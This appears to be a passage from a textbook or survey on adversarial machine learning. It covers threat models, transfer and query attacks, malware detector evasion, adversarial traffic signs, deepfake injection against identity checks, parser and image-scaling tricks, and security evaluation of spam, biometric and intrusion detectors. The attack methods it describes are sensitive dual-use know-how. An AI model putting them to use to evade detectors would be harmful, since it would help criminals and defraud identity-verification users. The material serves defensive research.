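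The choice of surrogate can make a transfer attack look weaker or stronger than it is. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks with 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences against adversarial examples, mostly added during training. Earlier researchers had prepared attacks only on undefended surrogates. On a set of small images, the best attack prepared on an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack prepared on a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) contains evidence that a favourable choice of surrogate, under permissive test conditions, can make an attack seem more transferable than it is.

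A designer cannot test every surrogate model an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing with some surrogates that are very similar to the target and some that are very different, judged by how the networks represent the same inputs internally. This covers more of the possible attacks than testing with one convenient model, but Cox and Bunzel accept that assessing the risk completely is impractical.

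### What the interface discloses

Researchers use "black-box" for attackers with quite different access to the target. Demontis and colleagues' attacker cannot query it, while Papernot and colleagues' can request a label for any input. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and found that the term could also cover an attacker who receives a full gradient with each answer.

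An explanation here is extra output that helps a user understand a decision. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that affected the decision. A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a slightly higher income. Both can help an attacker, because the map may show her which features to change and the counterfactual gives her a point just across the decision boundary.

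Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate model knowledge, which is what the attacker knows about the parameters, architecture and training data, from interface disclosure, which is what the running system returns. The invented spam filter shows why they need separate entries, because a spammer with no access to the model could still learn its weights from what the filter returns. If it returned its score, she could learn the weight of every word by sending one message per word. If it returned the gradient of the score as an explanation, she would need only one message, because that gradient is the list of weights.

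The saving in queries can be large for neural networks too. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues copied a digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy a classifier trained on census records. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own.

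Explanations don't always help an attacker this much. Ratings of individual pixels didn't help to copy an image classifier in one of the studies, and with gradients an attacker still needed 2.5 million queries, down from the 20 million mentioned above. Removing explanations from the interface may not be enough to stop an attacker, who can sometimes derive a substitute from the target's ordinary answers or obtain a report that the system produced for somebody else.

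Oksuz and colleagues studied privacy attacks and model copying, but not evasion. Their distinction still matters for evasion because a copied model is a surrogate fitted to the target. A threat model should list the four components of θ, the number of queries, and exactly what each query returns (label, score, gradient or other explanation).

### The case for assuming full knowledge

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle and contrast it with security by obscurity, which relies on keeping details of the system secret. Biggio and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers and ask designers to make realistic and minimal assumptions about what they can keep fully secret.

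One reason to test against an attacker with full knowledge is that an employee may take the model with her, or a customer may reverse-engineer the copy on his own computer. Another is that such a test sets an upper limit on the damage that less informed attackers with the same goal and capability can do. This holds only if the designer has found the best attack, which the testers of the PDF detectors at first had not.

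Keeping a classifier's parameters secret also gives less protection than keeping a cipher's key secret. A key is random and easy to replace, and normal use of a sound cipher reveals nothing about it. A classifier's parameters come from data that an attacker may be able to approximate, and every answer the classifier gives reveals something about them. Replacing them means retraining, and a model retrained on similar data may still be vulnerable to much the same attacks.

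### The case against

Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their parameters closely. They also argue that companies can largely counter query-based attacks by limiting query rates. That leaves transfer attacks as the most realistic threat. If they are right about access, a designer who prepares only for attackers with full knowledge is spending effort on a threat that seldom appears. A later section discusses surveys of real systems that bear on this question.

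Preparing for that attacker reduces accuracy for ordinary users. On unaltered small images, the defended models in Fenaux and colleagues' collection averaged 87.72% accuracy and the undefended ones 94.02%. The two groups contain different networks, so not all of the gap is due to the defences, but a loss of this size would affect users whether or not anyone attacks.

A full-knowledge test can also fail to separate good designs from bad ones. All 60 of the deepfake detectors failed on at least 89% of the pictures under white-box attack, and most failed on nearly all of them. Tests with surrogates would be more informative for a designer choosing between the detectors, because their results differed widely in those tests.

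Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of keeping secret whether the target is defended, by treating the choice of models as a game. The figures below show the share of pictures that the target misclassified under one of their attacks on a large collection of photographs, including those it would have misclassified without the attack.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prepared on an undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
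| Attack prepared on a defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best when her surrogate model matches the target. If the designer announces a defended model, she uses a defended surrogate and the target misclassifies 36.41% of images. If the designer instead chooses at random, using an undefended model 21.53% of the time and a defended one otherwise, and keeps the choice secret, she can't match it reliably and the expected share falls to 36.07%. Secrecy therefore reduces misclassification by 0.34 percentage points, while openly using a defended model instead of an undefended one reduces it by almost 22. Across nine attacks and two sets of images, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

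Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can harm security, and point out that the attacker learns just one fact about the target. The effect is real in their game, but too small to justify much secrecy about whether a defence exists. Hiding the parameters helps far more against an attacker with one poorly matched surrogate and no feedback, as shown by the fall from 99.78% to 7.21% for the deepfake detectors. Most of that advantage disappears when she has many surrogates and can see which attempts succeed. The value of obscurity therefore depends heavily on how much she can learn from the interface and how often she may try.

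### Inferring the attacker from her attacks

A designer could avoid some of this argument by finding out what the actual attacker knows. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) tried to infer this from observed attacks. Their method looks for a combination of knowledge, capability and objective that would make the observed changes the attacker's best choice.

When the target is a linear model, a designer provably cannot infer a unique combination of the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal from an attack. Whichever two of these are fixed, some value of the third makes the attack optimal. Suppose a spammer keeps adding "thesis" to her messages and never "seminar", although "seminar" would help her more. She may not know the weight of "seminar", her software may be unable to insert it, or she may want the filter to start blocking mail about theses. The designer cannot tell which explanation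 is right from the messages alone.

In experiments with simulated attackers, the method reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often recovered the wrong attacker. Choi and colleagues scored recovery so that 1 means as good as knowing the truth and 0 means no better than the initial guess. For linear models, the score for the attacker's capability fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with sixteen, even though the researchers gave the method some extra information. Recovery was better for models with curved decision boundaries, because attacks on different inputs then provide different information. For these models, the method recovered capability and objective almost fully on artificial data. Knowledge remained the hardest to infer, scoring about 0.5 for models with twelve features, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 made almost no difference.

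Defending against an inferred attacker can help even when the inference is wrong. Choi and colleagues retrained a linear classifier on handwritten digits to resist the attacker they had inferred. They had almost no success in recovering what the true attacker knew, yet the retraining gave 95 to 97% of the improvement they got by using the true attacker. However, even using the true attacker raised the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class by only 0.065.

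The method also needs information that many designers lack. Choi and colleagues supplied it with each altered input, the original, and the mathematical form of the attacker. A company running a spam filter rarely sees the message as it was before the spammer changed it. The method also starts from attacks that have already happened, so the designer still has to decide what to assume before deployment.

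### Matching the assumption to the decision

A designer should assume the attacker has full knowledge when making decisions that are slow or expensive to reverse. The company selling the malware detector in the earlier example may keep the same features and learning algorithm for years, and it installs a copy on every customer's computer. It should choose between designs assuming that the ransomware author has read everything on that computer. It should assume the same when it judges a new defence, because a defence tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it may work only for that reason. The section on security evaluation covers adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

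For a classifier that stays on the company's own servers, limited attacker knowledge is the better assumption when choosing pre-trained models and training data. The tests should include surrogates built on the same public model and data as the classifier, some with defences and some without. If attacks transfer much better from surrogates that share the pre-trained model, the company has a reason to use a different one or train its own. Full-knowledge tests are still useful for measuring how vulnerable the classifier would be after a leak.

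The query-only attacker matters most when the company designs the interface. The company must decide whether the detector reports only "blocked" or also gives a risk score and the function calls that raised it. A security analyst may need those details, but an anonymous user who can keep uploading files probably doesn't. The company must also decide how many versions of a file one user may test, and whether to monitor queries for signs of an attack. None of these limits applies to the copy on the customer's computer, which the ransomware author can test offline as often as she likes. A second check on the company's servers would at least force her to reveal some of her attempts to the company.

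Secrecy is most useful for things the company can change quickly, such as the exact decision threshold or the choice between several models on its servers. These are easy to keep private, and the attacker has to work them out again after each change. The company should still test what happens when the attacker knows them, and should avoid relying on any secret whose exposure would make the detector unusable.

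## What can an attacker change, and in which part of the system?

After settling what the attacker knows, a designer still has to specify Φ(D), the set of altered samples the attacker can produce. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually allow any image within a fixed distance of the original. That limit is easy to work with, but it describes few real attackers. A malware author has to deliver a program that runs, and someone who uses a sticker to fool a car's camera can't control the lighting when the camera photographs it.

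### Changes of bounded size

Researchers measure the distance with a norm, which turns a list of changes into one number. If δ is the list of changes to a picture, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value, the two most common norms are

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Suppose a grey picture has four pixels, each with the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker adds 8 to every pixel, the L∞ norm of the change is 8 and the L2 norm is √(4 × 64) = 16. If she adds 16 to only one pixel, the L∞ norm doubles to 16, but the L2 norm is still 16. A limit on L∞ therefore allows faint changes everywhere, while a limit on L2 also allows a strong change in one spot.

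In a picture of realistic size, L2 and L∞ limits allow very different changes. Adding 8 to every value of a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives an L2 norm of about 3,104. With the same L2 allowance, the attacker could instead turn a block of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white. The L∞ limit of 8 used in the deepfake tests described earlier rules that out. A third measure, L0, counts the changed values and ignores the size of each change. The spammer who may alter a fixed number of words works under an L0 limit.

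These limits are popular for three good reasons. They are easy to enforce, because the attacker's program only has to trim the changes back to the allowed range after each step along the gradient. Research groups that use the same limit can compare their results. And if the limit is small enough, the altered picture still shows the same thing, so nobody has to check thousands of pictures by eye.

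The limit on changes to pixel values can misdescribe an attacker by forbidding changes she could easily make and allowing others she could not. For example, it forbids shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which alters many values a great deal but looks the same to a person. She may also have no reason to keep her changes faint if no person will ever look at the picture. Yet the limit allows her to add exactly 3 to every pixel value in the sky behind a traffic sign, which is beyond her.

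A distance between lists of numbers means even less for programs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead uses a relation between programs, in which P′ follows P if the attacker can transform P into P′. A detector is robust in this sense if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every program that follows P.

### Why a set of feature values may match no real object

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes how changes to real objects relate to changes in feature values. The problem space contains the real objects, such as programs, emails and printed signs. A feature mapping φ converts an object *z* into a list of feature values *x* = φ(*z*), and the classifier processes only *x*. A researcher can edit *x* directly in a simulation, but a real attacker has to apply some transformation T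 to the object. The classifier then receives φ(T(*z*)), which may differ from the feature values the attacker wanted.

An optimiser that treats the features as independent can arrive at a combination of values that no object can have. For example, if a spam filter counts both the words and the distinct words in a message, lowering the first count and raising the second may give five words and eight distinct words, which is impossible. In other cases the object can exist but is useless to the attacker. An app that earns money by secretly sending text messages may look harmless without the permission to send them, but then it can't send any.

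The mapping also discards information, such as the word order in a spam message, so a spammer can't work out which message to write from a list of feature values alone. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "inverse feature-mapping problem" for the task of finding an object with given features. The problem is easier for images, because a neural network's features change smoothly with the pixels and the attacker can use the gradient to work out which pixels to change. With software she usually can't do this, and has to search for a suitable change by trial and error or with an approximate mapping.

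Real changes also have by-products. To add one function call to a program, the attacker may have to add valid parameters and the code on which the function depends. If δ is the change she wanted and η the by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, the classifier receives

φ(T(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

The by-products of a change may help or harm the attacker. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Adding the first is the better choice, because it lowers the malware score by 0.5. Removing the second would lower the score more on its own, but the available way of removing it also adds the third, whose weight cancels the gain.

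Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature values exists within the same limits. So if the designer has described those limits correctly and no allowed combination of feature values fools the classifier, no real object will fool it either. But a successful attack on feature values guarantees a real one only if the attacker can set the features freely, as she roughly can with the pixels of a digital picture. Even there, pixel values must be whole numbers, and saving the picture can erase very small changes.

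### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack on real objects to state four constraints. The entries below apply these constraints to three attackers in this field.

| Constraint | Malware file | Spam email | Sticker on a traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Adding code, renaming parts, encrypting text strings | Adding, dropping or misspelling words | Printing shapes and colours on the sign's surface only |
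| Preserved meaning | The program still does its damage | The reader still understands the offer and wants the product | Drivers still recognise the sign |
| Plausibility | An analyst takes it for an ordinary program | It resembles mail that somebody might send | It resembles graffiti or wear |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives the removal of unused code | The change survives spelling correction | The change survives distance, angle, lighting and the camera's own processing |

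No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues count a program's meaning as preserved if the altered version passes the same tests as the original. This check can miss differences that the tests don't cover. Plausibility is even harder to check automatically, and researchers have sometimes asked people to judge the altered objects. A designer should require plausibility only where somebody will inspect the object, and few people inspect an app's code before they install it.

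The constraint on preprocessing can also help the designer find weak features. In an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, researchers found that the classifier relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects. An attacker can easily add a font, and fonts have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious. If the designer removes such a feature, attacks that depend on it will fail.

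### Malware that still has to work

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their ideas on DREBIN, a linear detector that records which permissions, web addresses, function calls and other components an Android app contains. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge. Their software took working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind a condition that is always false but difficult for an analysis program to resolve. The inserted code never runs, so in principle the malware behaves as before, while the detector records the features of harmless software.

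They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Excluding apps on which their transplantation tool crashed, they modified every malicious app that the detector had caught so that it evaded detection. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases. The attack worked equally well on Sec-SVM, a version of the detector that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Changing more features took little extra effort because each piece of transplanted code adds several. Earlier tests overestimated the protection because they were based on the number of features changed.

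It was less certain how well the altered apps worked. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes files that are merely valid from those that run and those that keep their full malicious function. Pierazzi and colleagues had installed and started their apps on an emulator (software that imitates a phone), which they acknowledged was only a basic check.

Scano and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter test. They ran the original and the altered app on a real phone for four minutes each, used a program to press the buttons, and recorded calls to security-relevant functions. An altered app failed if it crashed or did not make a call recorded in the original app's run. They tested their own attack, DroidBreaker, and several older ones, including ADE and AdvDroidZero, which only needs to query the detector. For ADE, they had to use altered apps that its developers had released.

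| Attack | Passed the basic check | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The original code of Pierazzi and colleagues built only four altered apps out of 100 against DREBIN, and none against Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues traced the failures to faults in how the code inserted its pieces, and the attack recovered once they fixed these faults. They give the number of repaired apps that kept their behaviour as 32 in one place and 38 in another. The 2019 claim that an attacker could produce working malware in bulk was therefore premature for that software, although the idea behind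 it was sound.

Scano and colleagues were also evaluating competitors' attacks. They attribute all four of DroidBreaker's failures to the unpacking and monitoring tools, which may have caused some of the older attacks' failures too. A missing function call doesn't prove that the malware has become harmless either. Still, such errors can't easily explain the gap between 46 and 8, and ADE's altered apps crashed in 30 cases.

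DroidBreaker does better because it makes small edits. In the full-knowledge tests it altered 8.6 components per app on average and increased the file size by 0.17%, while the repaired transplantation attack altered 913.5 components and added almost 24%. Small edits also help when the attacker can only send queries. With 40 queries against DREBIN, AdvDroidZero evaded detection with 84% of the older apps, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% both evaded detection and still worked. For DroidBreaker the figures are 94% and 86%. The need to keep the malware working nearly halves AdvDroidZero's success but reduces DroidBreaker's only slightly, so a designer can't rely on this requirement for protection.

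Detectors that run a program and record its behaviour force the attacker to add calls that execute, rather than dead code. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack of this kind using Windows malware, in which 89% of the altered programs kept their function.

### Stickers on traffic signs

A sticker has to work in pictures that the attacker will never see. She can prepare for this by optimising the average over many viewing conditions:

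maximise the average of G(t(*x* + m · δ)) over conditions t

Here *x* is a picture of the sign, and m is 1 on the sign's surface and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker changes only what she can touch. Each t is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, and G measures how far the classifier's output has moved towards the error she wants. She must also limit δ to colours that a printer can reproduce. The method has limits, as Pierazzi and colleagues' comparison of attacks shows. Printed spectacle frames that fooled a face recognition system still worked when the wearer turned their head, but depended on the lighting and the distance to the camera.

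In the best-known early experiment, in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained themselves misclassified it as a speed limit sign in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed limit signs that consistently misled the sign reader built into a production vehicle on the road, and claimed to be the first such success against a commercial system.

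*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success rates were much lower than academic results had suggested.

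One likely reason is that many commercial systems have a spatial memory, separate from the classifier, that keeps a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, the attacker has to fool it in every frame of the approach. If the camera takes 40 usable pictures and the stickers hide the sign in each with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance of hiding it throughout is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Consecutive frames look alike, so the errors aren't independent, and the true chance would lie between 13% and 95%.

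The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there. Again assuming independence, a fake that the classifier accepts in 5% of frames has an 87% chance of being accepted at least once. A designer could require several detections before the system registers a sign, but that would make hiding a real one easier. Most of the earlier experiments reported a success rate per picture, which isn't enough to show whether either attack would work on the whole system, so the designer has to test that system over a complete approach.

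### Faces in front of the camera and behind it

An attacker can try to impersonate someone to a face verification system by showing the camera a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. This is a presentation attack, as were the gelatin fingers that Matsumoto tried on fingerprint readers. According to Roli and colleagues, the European project TABULA RASA also demonstrated successful fakes against systems that recognise people by their voice or their walk. Avoiding recognition was easier than impersonation in 2013, when Roli and colleagues noted that a hat or a pair of glasses was often enough to evade a surveillance system looking for people on a watch list.

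A fake in front of the camera has some of the sticker's problems. Paper is flat and reflects light differently from skin, and a screen may flicker. An attacker who can replace the camera's output with her own video avoids these problems. This is called an injection attack. She needs a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as an ordinary camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the attack. In the simpler one, the attacker plays prepared pictures or footage of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the attacker, and software swaps the victim's face onto hers as she moves.

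The live version matters most for banks and other companies that check new customers' identities online. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) gives a threat model for these checks. The system compares the face in the video with the photograph on an identity document, and separately runs a liveness check, meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. It accepts the customer only if both tests succeed. The attacker has stolen a document with the victim's photograph and uses that photograph to generate the video in real time. The system compares the video with the same photograph, so the attacker already has the image her fake must match.

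There is less evidence here than for malware about whether attacks succeed. In a small simulated set-up, *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) found that face-swapped video made with a free tool passed a check for blinking and eye movements. The check was home-made, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, summarises a broader test in which fakes could bypass many commercial services at high rates. The leading services tended to check that the customer had performed the right action, but not where the video came from. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) mentions the widely reported transfer of $25 million after a deepfake of a finance chief deceived an employee on a video call, but that case involved no face verification system.

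An L∞ limit is realistic for injected video, because the attacker sets every pixel value herself and can add faint, precisely calculated changes, as long as they survive video compression. With a printed photograph, she has to design for paper, light and distance. A designer who tests only printed photographs would therefore miss an attacker with much finer control. The 2013 framework by Roli and colleagues could encourage this mistake, because it excludes attacks on physical equipment such as sensors. A virtual camera bypasses the sensor, but it still feeds manipulated data to the classifier, so it belongs in the threat model.

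The boundary between the two kinds of attack isn't always clear. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes an attack on face recognition systems that measure depth by projecting a pattern of light. The attacker shines a calculated pattern of her own onto a live face, which makes the depth measurements wrong even though she hasn't tampered with the system's software or held up a fake face.

### Parsers and image scaling

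Before any input reaches the classifier, it passes through components that are not learned from data, including parsers, whose errors Roli and colleagues warned about in 2014. A parser reads a file and extracts the content from which the system computes features. The program that later opens the file has its own parser, which may interpret the file differently.

Many programs try to repair damaged files so that users can read them. Suppose an attacker damages an attachment slightly, so that the mail filter's parser fails and returns no words, while the recipient's reader repairs the file and displays the full text. The invented spam filter would let this message through. Retraining the classifier wouldn't help, because it gets no words from the attachment to learn from. The designer should make the system treat a parsing failure as a distinct result and, where possible, use the same parser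 as the program that will open the file.

Scano and colleagues' experiments show a related weakness. An Android app lists its components in a file called the manifest. DroidBreaker adds components to the list but marks them as disabled, so Android doesn't check whether the corresponding code exists. A detector that builds its features from the manifest still counts them as part of the app, although Android does not. If the detector's parser skipped disabled components, this change would have no effect.

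Two of the apps were protected against repackaging, and a standard unpacking tool lost essential files from them. As a result, the apps broke even when the researchers rebuilt them without changes. A detector that relied on such a tool could miss whatever was in the lost files.

Commercial malware scanners depend partly on components that recognise known files instead of learning from examples. Scano and colleagues uploaded 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 27% of about 70 scanners flagged each one. The share fell to 22% when they signed the same apps with a different certificate, which changes the file's digital fingerprint but none of its code. DroidBreaker's edits, with at most ten queries per app, reduced it to 13%. Re-signing therefore accounted for more than a third of the total drop, although it leaves the app's behaviour and almost all of its features unchanged.

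Image classifiers take pictures of a fixed size, so an untrained and easily overlooked preprocessing step shrinks larger ones. If it shrinks a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 in the simplest way, it keeps only one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can set them to the values of a different picture. At full size a person sees the original with faint speckling, while the classifier receives the other picture. Pierazzi and colleagues mention these scaling attacks as a case where knowing the preprocessing helps the attacker.

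The attack depends on how the system shrinks the picture. If each new pixel is the average of the 16 old pixels it replaces, changing one old pixel from black to white moves the average by only about 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. To move it far, the attacker has to change most of the block, which makes the change visible in the full-size picture. Averaging takes little computation. The designer can also show human reviewers the shrunken picture, so that they judge what the classifier received. A robustness test that starts from pictures already at 224 by 224 can't reveal the weakness, whatever the L∞ limit or the strength of the simulated attack, because it begins after the step the attacker exploits.

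## How can security be measured before deployment?

A security evaluation measures a system's performance under simulated attacks of increasing strength before deployment. Ordinary test data contain no attacks aimed at the new system, and adding random variation doesn't help much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

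Biggio and colleagues proposed a four-step procedure for measuring security in 2014. The designer takes the attack scenario from the threat model, describes how the attack changes the data, builds training and test sets that fit this description, and measures performance on them in the usual way.

### Mixing attacked and untouched samples

An attack may affect only some of the data, so Biggio and colleagues give every sample a flag A, which is true if the attacker has manipulated the sample. If X stands for the features and Y for the class, the samples of one class follow a mixture of two distributions:

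p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) · p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) · p(A = false | Y)

The untouched samples keep the distribution of the data the designer collected, so the stationarity assumption still holds for them. The attacked samples have a separate distribution, and p(A = true | Y) is the share of each class that the attacker controls. The designer chooses these quantities separately for training and test data. She also sets the class proportions, p(Y), which some attackers can change.

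The distribution of altered spam has no known formula, so the designer runs the simulated attack on real spam and treats the results as a sample from that distribution. She sorts the samples into pools, one for each combination of class and flag (altered or not). To build a test set, she draws a class at random, then a flag, then a sample from the matching pool, repeating until the set is large enough. She builds a training set the same way, except that in some poisoning attacks each poisoned sample depends on the ones already in the set, so she has to create those one at a time.

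Suppose an attacker has altered half of the spam in a test set. If the filter blocks 95% of the unaltered spam and 20% of the altered spam, it blocks 57.5% overall, but that figure depends on the guess that half the spam is altered. If the designer alters all of the spam, the result is 20%, which measures how well the filter handles spammers who attack, however many there are. Biggio and colleagues altered every malicious test sample in both of their evasion experiments.

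The designer measures the system's performance under increasingly strong attacks. Depending on the threat model, strength can mean the number of words a spammer may change, how much an image may be altered, or the share of the training data that the attacker supplies. The plot of performance against attack strength is called the security evaluation curve. Its value at strength zero is the ordinary test result, measured without an attack.

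### A spam filter attacked by hand

This example uses a new invented filter with five words in its vocabulary. The weights are +2.0 for "prize", +1.5 for "free", +1.0 for "click", −1.8 for "meeting" and −1.2 for "thesis". The filter adds a constant called the bias, here −1.0, to each message's total and blocks the message if the result is zero or more. This has the same effect as setting a threshold of 1 on the sum of the weights.

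A message containing "prize", "free" and "click" scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 3.5. A spammer who knows the weights starts with the largest one. She hides "prize" by misspelling it, which lowers the score to 1.5. The next largest weight in magnitude belongs to "meeting", and adding that word brings the score to −0.3, so the message gets through after two changes.

The designer needs more messages to draw a curve and a second filter to make a choice. Suppose the second filter gives +1.5 to each of the three spam words and −0.8 to both "meeting" and "thesis", and has the same bias as the first.

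| Spam message contains | First filter: score | Changes needed | Second filter: score | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, free, click | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| prize, free | 2.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| free, click | 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| prize | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without an attack, both filters block all four messages. When the spammer may make one change per message, the first filter blocks two and the second blocks three. With two changes, the first blocks none and the second still blocks one. The second filter blocks more messages under attack because it spreads its weight evenly, so no single misspelling helps the spammer much.

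The second filter also blocks more legitimate mail. An invitation containing "free", "click" and "meeting" scores −0.3 on the first filter and gets through, but it scores 1.2 on the second and is blocked. Comparing how much spam two filters catch is only fair if they block about the same amount of legitimate mail.

### Eight spam filters

Biggio and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on TREC 2007, a public archive of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. They took the first 20,000 messages in order of arrival, trained on the first half and tested on the second. They built eight filters by using two learning methods, the support vector machine and logistic regression, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. All eight were linear, like the toy filters.

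The score for each spam filter took false positives into account. It was the area under the plot of the share of spam blocked against the share of legitimate mail blocked, limited to decision thresholds at which the filter blocked at most 10% of legitimate mail.

The filters were almost equal on unaltered mail but differed widely under attack. Every filter's score fell to zero once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter. A score of zero means that the filter misses all the spam at any threshold that blocks up to a tenth of legitimate mail. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, and Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose it.

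The test assumes that the spammer knows the whole filter and can add or misspell any word, so the figure of 30 to 50 words applies to an unusually capable spammer. It also counts every change equally, although thirty extra words at the bottom of an email would barely affect her offer and thirty misspellings could make it unreadable. The ranking of the filters is more useful to the designer, but it comes from one archive and one kind of attack, and the order might differ for a less informed spammer.

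### One fake out of two

The second experiment tested the common belief that a biometric system is safer if it checks both a face and a fingerprint than if it checks a single trait, because an impostor would apparently have to fake both.

The system gives the face and the fingerprint a matching score each, then combines the scores into a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that pair of scores is among genuine users than among impostors. It accepts the person if the ratio reaches a threshold. Biggio and colleagues treated the two scores as independent within each group, so the overall ratio is the product of the face and fingerprint ratios.

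The multiplication creates a weakness. Suppose an impostor presents a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint and gets a score 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors. Her own face gets a score 100 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The product is 10,000 / 100 = 100, so if the threshold is 10, the system lets her in even though her face doesn't match.

Biggio and colleagues used scores that NIST had published for 517 people. Comparing each person with the other 516 gives 266,772 impostor attempts. Making hundreds of fake fingers would have been laborious, so they simulated the fakes by replacing one of the two scores for each impostor in the test set with the score of a randomly chosen genuine user.

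At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine attempts, the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors who didn't fake anything. The rate rose to about 10% with a perfect fake face and about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. The difference probably arises because the fingerprint scores separated people better, so the rule relied on them more heavily.

The test makes modest assumptions about what the impostor knows. She knows whom she is impersonating and which traits the system checks, but not how it combines the scores. The test also assumes a perfect fake, which always scores as well as the real finger or face. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic and call for realistic models of how fakes score. Real gelatin fingers would probably succeed less than 70% of the time. On the other hand, the test never lets the impostor fake both traits. Its results refute the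 claim that she must, but they don't give the success rate of any actual fake.

### Poisoned network traffic

The third experiment dealt with poisoning an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic for attempts to break in. The system in this experiment learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Because normal traffic changes, the operator regularly retrains the system on recent, unlabelled traffic, and an attacker can send packets while the operator is collecting it.

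The system describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it, ignoring the order of the bytes. An attacker can therefore take a packet from an intrusion she is planning and shuffle its bytes without changing the features the system computes. The shuffled packet is harmless, so a filter for known intrusions should let it through.

The designer has to choose a setting called γ (gamma), which determines how similar the classifier considers two packets *x* and *x′*:

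similarity = exp(−γ ‖*x* − *x′*‖²)

If the squared distance between two packets is 10, the similarity is 0.7% for γ = 0.5 and 90% for γ = 0.01. A larger γ therefore makes the kernel narrower, so each training packet affects a smaller region around it.

Biggio and colleagues trained on 20,000 normal packets from one day of a web server's traffic and tested on 20,000 from the next day, plus 205 packets from real intrusions. Without poisoning, the narrow kernel did slightly better than the wide one. Once about 1% of the training data was poisoned, it did worse, and it kept getting worse as the poisoned share grew. The wide kernel's performance barely changed until the poisoned share passed 30%, and then declined very slightly. With the narrow kernel, the classifier forms a separate peak of normality around every training packet, including the poisoned ones, so the later intrusion scores as normal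 because it falls on one of these peaks. With the wide kernel, the many normal packets outweigh the few poisoned ones.

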